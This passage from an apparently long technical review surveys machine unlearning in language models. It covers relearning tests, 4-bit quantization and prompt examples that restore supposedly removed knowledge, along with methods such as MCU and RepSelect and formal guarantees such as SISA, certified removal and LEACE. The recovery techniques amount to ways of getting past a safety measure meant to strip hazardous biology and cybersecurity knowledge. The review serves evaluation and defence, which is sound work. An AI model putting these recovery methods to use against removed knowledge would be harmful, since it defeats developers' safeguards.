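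The test can be run on any kind of edit, since it needs only the edited weights. But failing to recover the facts is weaker evidence of removal for some edits than for others. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts that a method has hidden one by one in separate parts of the model. ROME and MEMIT come close to doing that. They compute a separate key and value for each fact, so relearning one fact need not undo the change to another. In a deliberately hard case, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays through the first half of its layers, then hid some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. After retraining, accuracy on the hidden ones rose to 83%. However, a single training run had hidden all these birthdays together, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test would work on fact-by-fact edits.

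It also can't be used on a skill, which is what UNLEARN removes. Arithmetic, for example, can't be split into independent parts, because practice on half of a set of sums helps with the other half. The best available comparison is to check whether the edited model learns the skill any faster than a model that never had it, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology.

### Recovery without retraining

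Another way to rule out fresh teaching is to quantise the model, which saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of values that can be stored in fewer bits. The rounding uses no text about the removed facts, so any fact that returns was still in the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten knowledge when stored with 4 bits per weight, but behave much like the full-precision versions with 8 bits.

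Whether rounding erases an edit can depend on the number of bits. Suppose weights range from −1 to 1. Four bits allow 16 values, about 0.125 apart, and eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.008 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, 4-bit rounding turns both numbers into 0.5, which erases the edit. Eight-bit rounding gives about 0.523 and 0.477, which preserves it.

The finding concerns training-based methods, which often change many weights by tiny amounts. Neuron pruning should be safer because it sets weights to exactly zero, and rounding normally leaves zeros unchanged. A projection or a rank-one edit can spread small changes over a whole matrix, so rounding might undo part of it. These are predictions from the arithmetic, and the effect isn't universal even for training-based methods. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose accuracy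 on the removed material fell to zero after repeated gradient ascent. Rounding its weights to 4 bits restored none of that accuracy, but retraining restored nearly all of it.

Evaluators can also look for the removed answer in the model's activations, commonly by training a probe like the one in Model Surgery to predict it. A failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models edited with RMU, even though carefully worded prompts can still get the knowledge out. Activations reflect only what the model computes for a particular text, and RMU trains the model to scramble them for texts about the removed subject.

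In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a second model in place of a probe. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all the TOFU authors and another on only the authors to be kept. They ran both models on a question about an omitted author, copied a single activation vector from the first model into the same layer of the second, and let the second finish the calculation. The second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens without the vector, presumably including many ordinary words that are easy to guess, and all of them with it. It had not been trained on the omitted authors, so the missing information must have been in the vector.

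For many questions the answer was complete before the last layer, and the layer where this happened varied widely from question to question. Finding the answer in the last layer would be unsurprising, because the model computes its output from that layer's vector. Kim and colleagues ran this experiment on an unedited model, so it doesn't test an edit, but it suggests that an edit at one late layer, whether made by training or by a formula, can leave the answer in earlier activations. The same set-up could test an edited model, by checking whether a model that never learned the answer can produce it from the edited model's activations.

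### Comparing activations before and after

Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for signs in the activations that would predict whether knowledge can return. They used training-based methods to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. At each layer they found the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, a technique called principal component analysis (PCA). They then measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane and averaged the distance over all $L$ layers:

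$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert p_\ell^{\text{after}}-p_\ell^{\text{before}}\rVert$$

The table shows results for 100 rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The original model's accuracy on the removed material was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after removal | Distance after removal | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after relearning |
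|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0% | 133 | 2.1% | 105 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three cases, but the distance was more than ten times as large in the one that relearning couldn't repair. The distance therefore helps to predict whether a damaged model will recover. It is weaker evidence of whether a particular piece of knowledge is gone, because the third model had lost nearly everything, including the material it was meant to keep. The measure also covers only the two strongest directions at each layer, so a fact stored along weaker ones could disappear or survive without changing the distance.

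The relearning in this table used the removed material itself, so it has the same weakness as Lo and colleagues' experiment. In one case the relearned model scored 83.8%, about five points above the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may reinforce useful features, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained on the material again.

Xu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with unrelated text, which can't teach a model the removed abstracts. This raised a model's score from 0% to 65.7%, compared with 79.2% for an equal amount of the removed material. Some of the 65.7% probably reflects general ability rather than recovered knowledge, because a model that has regained its English and programming will predict much of any abstract or program. Xu and colleagues don't compare it with a model that never saw the removed material, which would help show how much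 of the score is general ability.

Xu and colleagues' result closest to a weight edit comes from WAGLE, which trains only the weights with the most influence on the target. In Yi-6B it lowered accuracy on the removed material to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they didn't try retraining on the removed material in this experiment. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of that material was enough to restore a model. Accuracy on the material to be kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The result fits the evidence from LACUNA that the choice of weights may matter for erasure, but it's too weak to establish that it does.

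### Moving the change to weaker directions

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, proposed a reason why training-based removal is so easy to reverse. They sorted the directions in Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations by how much the activations vary along them on the forget set. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions. Relearning then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed the changes along weaker directions much less. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, their approximate formula for the share that relearning reverses in $T$ steps is

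$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose that $cT=1$. A direction with variance 4 then recovers by 98%, and one with variance 0.1 by about 10%. Ten times as much training would bring the weak direction to 63%, so by this formula the change makes recovery slower without preventing it. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker's training signals along weak directions tend to cancel out, which would make full recovery unreliable even with unlimited training.

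Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), also uses training. It removes the average activation's direction and the strongest remaining directions from the activations before computing the loss, so the training acts mainly on the weaker ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, on questions about cybersecurity, biology and the dates of events. MLP Breaking is a method that trains the MLP layers to give outputs at right angles to their original ones. The table shows its accuracy after relearning, with and without two additions. CIR is an earlier method that removes common directions from the gradient. Guessing would give about 25%.

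| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no removal | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone gains between one and four points here, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. With both, the scores are close to what guessing would give, and the models lose little general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the rise in accuracy during relearning. Adding MCU to CIR cut this rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points on the cybersecurity questions. About half of that reduction comes from a higher starting score (25.9% rather than 20.2%), so the score after relearning is a fairer measure.

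A control supports their explanation. When they removed the same number of middle-ranking directions instead of the dominant ones, relearned accuracy on cybersecurity was 36.9%, and with random directions it was 37.6%, both about the same as with CIR alone. On biology, however, a version that didn't treat the average direction separately reached 35.4% after relearning, worse than CIR without MCU.

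### One filtered update

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) applies a similar idea in a single change to the MLP weights, so it is much more like the edits in earlier sections. It starts from the observation that different facts share most of their mechanisms in the model. In a small Llama model, the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" was 84% similar to the change for another country's capital. Such a change harms other knowledge, and retraining on related facts can easily reverse it.

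RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA matrix on the forget set, so that the model openly shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. For each MLP matrix, it then adds up the gradients over the whole forget set to get a matrix $G$. It uses SVD to find the strongest directions of $G$ and shrinks the top $k$ of them, normally 512, on both the input and the output side. If the rank-one pieces of $G$ have sizes $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the result works out at

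$$G'=\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_i}\,u_iv_i^{\top}+\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad W'=W-\alpha G'$$

If the sizes are 8, 4, 2 and 1 and $k=3$, the new sizes are 0.5, 1, 2 and 1, so the strongest piece of the gradient becomes the weakest in the edit. Finally, RepSelect discards the LoRA matrix and keeps the edited weights.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's biology questions. The scores are average per-token probabilities of the correct answer. The relearning test again trains the model on different facts from those used to test it.

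| Test | Unedited model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt at recovery | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Relearning on related facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Further training on unrelated text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit rounding | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost the same (64.0% before the edit and 63.8% after). RepSelect also resisted recovery through the prompt. When Sondej and colleagues put five solved questions about other facts in the prompt, the accuracy of a model edited with NPO rose from 13.9% to 51.1%, close to the unedited model's 51.7%. The accuracy of a model edited with RepSelect stayed at about 0.1%.

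Sondej and colleagues report that, across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction after relearning was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method. In the table above, the reductions are 13 points for RepSelect and 2 for NPO. The ratios are large partly because the older methods had hardly removed anything. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount. When the researchers relaxed this limit on the biology questions, the older methods still stayed above 11%, so the limit doesn't explain the whole difference.

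Relearning still nearly doubled the probability of the correct answers, from 2.0% to 3.8%. When the relearned model wrote freely, its answers contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 28.3% for the unedited model. Sondej and colleagues don't include a model that never had the knowledge for comparison, so it's unclear how much of this is memory and how much is guesswork or common words.

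Habits returned much more readily than facts. For harmful answers about animal abuse, RepSelect's reduction in probability per token was only 13% after relearning. In Llama, the relearned model gave the harmful text a probability of 17.8% per token, higher than the unedited model's 15.6% before any further training. Sondej and colleagues argue that a 13% reduction per token leaves only about 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer, but that figure covers only one exact wording of the answer.

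If these explanations are right, UNLEARN's edit should be especially vulnerable to relearning. The matrix it subtracts came from training on the unwanted task, and further training on that task could add something similar back. Null-space edits such as AlphaEdit avoid the directions that ordinary text uses most, but in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, relearning still restored most of what AlphaEdit had removed. AlphaEdit chooses its directions using knowledge worth keeping, whereas RepSelect and MCU identify the dominant directions of the forget set. This difference may affect whether an edit lasts.

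## What can be proved about an edited model?

Failed attacks can't show that knowledge is gone, however many are tried, but a proof could rule out every attack. Researchers have proved strong results about removal, but only for special training methods, simple models or one layer at a time.

### Exact equality with retraining

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, achieve exact unlearning, the strict form of retraining equivalence, by letting each training example reach only a small part of the system. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), has four steps:

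1. Split the training data at random into separate shards and train one model on each.
2. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. To remove an example, return its model to the last state saved before that example arrived, and retrain from there without it.

The equality holds because the other models were never trained on the example, and the affected model restarts from a point before the example was used. But this assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the models. If they react to the models' outputs, their requests can depend on how the data was randomly split into shards. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to such requests by selecting the shards independently of one another.

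With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled removals 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and lost less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lost 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut this loss to about two points, but the guarantee then covers only the later training.

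Bogen and colleagues point out that these methods can't be applied to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B, because the shards have to be in place before training starts. Lizzo and Heck add that the special training process and the storage make SISA impractical for most large language models. A fact that appears in a thousand documents will probably be in all 20 shards, so removing it means retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many removal requests as shards.

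### A bounded difference from retraining

Certified removal allows a small difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\epsilon}\le\frac{P(\text{model after removal}\in S)}{P(\text{retrained model}\in S)}\le e^{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the two probabilities never differ by more than about 10.5%. Someone who starts with even odds on whether a model came from removal or from retraining could be at most 52.5% sure of either after examining all its weights. A looser version adds a small allowance $\delta$ for cases where this bound fails.

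Their method applies to linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Let $w$ be the trained weights, $\Delta$ the gradient of the removed example's share of the loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights are

$$w'=w+H^{-1}\Delta$$

Suppose a model with one weight has learned the average of 2, 4 and 9 by minimising squared error, so $w=5$. To remove the 9, we compute $\Delta=2(5-9)=-8$ and $H=2+2=4$. The formula gives $5-8/4=3$, which is exactly the average of 2 and 4.

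The result is exact because squared error is a quadratic function. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, a small error remains. One can measure it by the gradient of the loss at $w'$, which would be zero after perfect retraining. If no input vector is longer than 1, the size of this gradient is at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The bound grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a developer who keeps removing examples will eventually have to retrain.

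Removal can't be certified just because it leaves only a small error in the weights. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is non-zero only if a certain record was in the training data. If removal leaves that weight at 0.001 instead of zero, the model is almost identical to one retrained without the record, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the record was there. They therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide the error left by removal.

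This also rules out ordinary language models, because their loss isn't convex and developers normally train them without the random term. For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ would also have 49 quintillion entries. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the model, meets the definition without a removal step, but it usually makes the model considerably less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it as a substitute because each example still contributes something.

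### Is equality with retraining impossible?

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that "local" methods can't reach this standard. These methods, such as plain gradient ascent and NPO, use only gradients computed on the forget set. Developers usually train language models in stages, and two models that went through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. If a local method leaves the two models far apart, at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

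They prove that this happens for gradient ascent on linear regression models with more weights than examples. The reason is visible with a single weight $\theta$ and a forget example with input $x$ and answer $y$. A step of size $\eta$ that increases the squared error $(x\theta-y)^2$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+2\eta x(x\theta-y)$$

For two models at a distance $d$ from each other, the $y$ terms cancel, so

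$$d_{\text{new}}=(1+2\eta x^2)\,d$$

If $2\eta x^2=0.1$ and the models start 0.01 apart, they are 1.2 apart after 50 steps and 138 apart after 100.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The same multiplication applies to the distance between $\theta$ and $y/x$, the value that fits the forget example perfectly. Any model that starts with some error therefore moves away from that value, whatever the order of its training, and long gradient ascent would miss the retrained model even if only one order were possible. The argument also compares both models with a single retrained target. Retraining each model with its own order of stages would give two targets, and there would then be good reason for the edited models to differ.

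The order of training also matters in short runs. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then used the same local methods to remove them. Removal was usually slowest when the refusals came last. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when refusals came first and by 2.9 when they came last. In some models, the effect on GSM8K scores varied by more than 20 points depending on the order.

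In a smaller test, they taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then removed one. The other wording also faded, but only in two of the six training orders. So a developer who doesn't know a model's training history can't predict how far a local method's effects will spread. But the experiments don't measure how far any edited model is from a retrained one, so they don't show how badly it misses the standard.

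Yu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover methods that use retained data, change the original training or come with certificates. It therefore doesn't apply to most edits to chosen weights, since selective pruning, MEMIT and the null-space methods all use data about what to keep. Nobody has proved that these methods match retraining, but the theorem doesn't rule out that they could.

### When no linear predictor can find a concept

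A different kind of guarantee drops the comparison with retraining and asks whether anyone can read a concept from the model's activations. *LEACE* (2023), which is short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives an exact answer for linear predictors. Let $X$ be an activation vector and $Z$ its class, such as noun or verb. A linear predictor computes $b+WX$. The theorem is that no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean:

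$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every class } i$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so if all the class means are equal, it can't do better than giving that one prediction every time. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the best constant predictor slightly along the difference lowers the loss used in logistic regression.

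The theorem leads to a formula for the smallest edit that makes the means equal:

$$r(x)=x-A^{+}PA\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $A$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions that are correlated with the class, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the formula removes at most one direction. It removed 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, whereas an older method removed 360 and still left some of the information. LEACE edits activations, but a developer could make the same change by editing the weight matrices that take those activations as input and adding a constant term.

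Equal means do not imply that the information is gone. Suppose that an activation is a single number, that class A takes the values −1 and 1, and that class B takes −3 and 3, all equally often. Both means are zero. If we code the classes as −1 and 1, the average squared error of the predictor $b+wx$ is

$$1+b^2+5w^2$$

which is smallest when $b=w=0$, so the best linear predictor ignores $x$. But $x^2$ is always 1 for class A and 9 for class B, and so separates them perfectly.

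Even a straight cut-off that assigns every value above 2 to class B is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy.

A language model can make such information usable again, because its MLP layers aren't linear. Two neurons that switch off below zero are enough:

$$\max(0,\,x-2)+\max(0,\,-x-2)$$

This gives 0 for class A and 1 for class B, so any later layer can recover the class with a linear rule. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies the formula at every layer in turn, using the activations that the edited earlier layers produce. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. The model clearly used part-of-speech information, but each layer can still process its input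 non-linearly. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear method without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two further limits of the guarantee, which apply even to linear predictors. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the edit, and new data may have slightly different means. It also covers the population as a whole but not groups within it. For example, a hospital might share activations from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but want to hide which patients have a chest tube. Patients with a tube are more likely to have a collapsed lung. In the paper's tests, tubes remained detectable after the edit among patients with the same diagnosis.

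They prove that some compromise is unavoidable. Suppose that the tube makes no difference to the mean within either diagnosis, so the means are $m_1$ with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ without. If 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 20% of the others do, the overall means for the two tube groups differ by

$$(0.8-0.2)(m_1-m_0)$$

This is zero only if $m_1=m_0$, and then no linear predictor can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital can hide the tube overall or within each diagnosis, but it can't do both without losing the linear signal it wanted to share. The same choice would arise for a language model whenever an unwanted concept is correlated with a useful one.

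### What the weight edits prove

The formulas behind weight edits also have exact consequences, but these are narrower still.

| Edit | What the algebra guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron pruning | the deleted neurons add nothing, for any input | whether other neurons do the same work |
| Projection on the output side, as in ProFS | the edited matrix never writes along the removed directions | whether other matrices write along them |
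| UNLEARN | the new weights are the old ones minus a known matrix | whether that matrix contains the skill |
| ROME | the chosen key returns the chosen value | whether another prompt avoids that key |
| Null-space edits | the edited layer treats protected inputs as before | whether the unwanted knowledge is gone |
| PISCES | the edited vectors contain set amounts of the chosen features, up to a small error | whether other features or layers carry the concept |

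The proofs for null-space edits concern what the edit preserves. They would also hold for an edit that did nothing, so experiments are needed to test whether an edit has removed the dangerous knowledge. Ronchetti, for example, proves that OBU has no effect on activations inside the protected directions of an edited layer. These directions account for 95% of the squared length of the sampled harmless activations. The edit can change how the layer treats the other 5%, which corresponds to about 22% of the activations' typical length, since $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$.

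UNLEARN guarantees the least about removal, because anyone who has the matrix it subtracted can add it back and recover the original weights exactly. A projection destroys part of a matrix, and nobody can reconstruct that part from the edited matrix alone, but the rest of the model may supply the same information. Kim and colleagues found that the layer by which a model has completed its answer varies from question to question, so a proof about one layer may not cover many of the answers.

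Proving that a fact is absent from an edited model requires showing that none of the remaining weights depends on it. This is very hard after ordinary training, because every text can change every weight. A proof is easier if the developer controls from the start which text changes which weights, as in SGTM, which reserves some weights for an unwanted subject. If every text were labelled correctly and nothing else in training mixed the reserved weights with the rest, deleting the reserved weights would exactly remove the influence of texts about that subject. In practice, labels are incomplete, and the proof fails because unlabelled texts about the subject can change the remaining weights.

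### Should these methods be called unlearning?

Almost no edit to a language model comes with a proof of removal, so some researchers object to calling it removal. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data from a model, which is most clearly done by retraining, from suppressing certain outputs. They class edits to a finished model as suppression and think these edits have more in common with alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers want. Suppression probably won't satisfy a law that requires the removal of training data.

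Yoon and colleagues go further in their ICML 2026 position paper and would classify much of the field's work by intent. They would call NPO "suppression", RMU "obfuscation" and the overwriting of facts "knowledge editing". They also accept an uncomfortable consequence of tying the term "unlearning" to retraining: true unlearning must remove any general skill that the model has because of the forget set, however useful.

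By this standard, UNLEARN is misnamed, because it targets a skill, not a set of training records. "Approximate unlearning" is also a loose label, since almost any edit qualifies if the permitted distance from the retrained model is large enough. The label means little unless researchers also state that distance and how they measured it.

The strongest reason to accept other standards is that retraining often doesn't achieve what people want. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but included people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still draw something very like him. Perfect removal of the copyrighted pictures would therefore not satisfy Disney if it objects to what the model draws. A model can also reason about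 a removed fact if a user supplies it in the prompt.

The law also sometimes accepts less than deletion. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled on requests to remove search results about a person. Google had to hide the links in its European versions, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Whether the right to erasure covers trained models is still disputed. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than demand perfect results. Even Guo and colleagues, who proposed certified removal, accept that a weaker standard may meet a data owner's expectations.

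For a company that keeps control of its model, reliable non-disclosure can therefore be a sensible goal. If it releases the weights, a claim of inaccessibility against a stated list of attacks is more useful, because others can test the claim. Yoon and colleagues don't dispute the value of such goals. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each qualifier commits researchers to a particular guarantee and matching evidence. This seems the best solution, because the word is too well established to disappear and a reader deciding whether to trust an edited model needs to know which guarantee it comes with.
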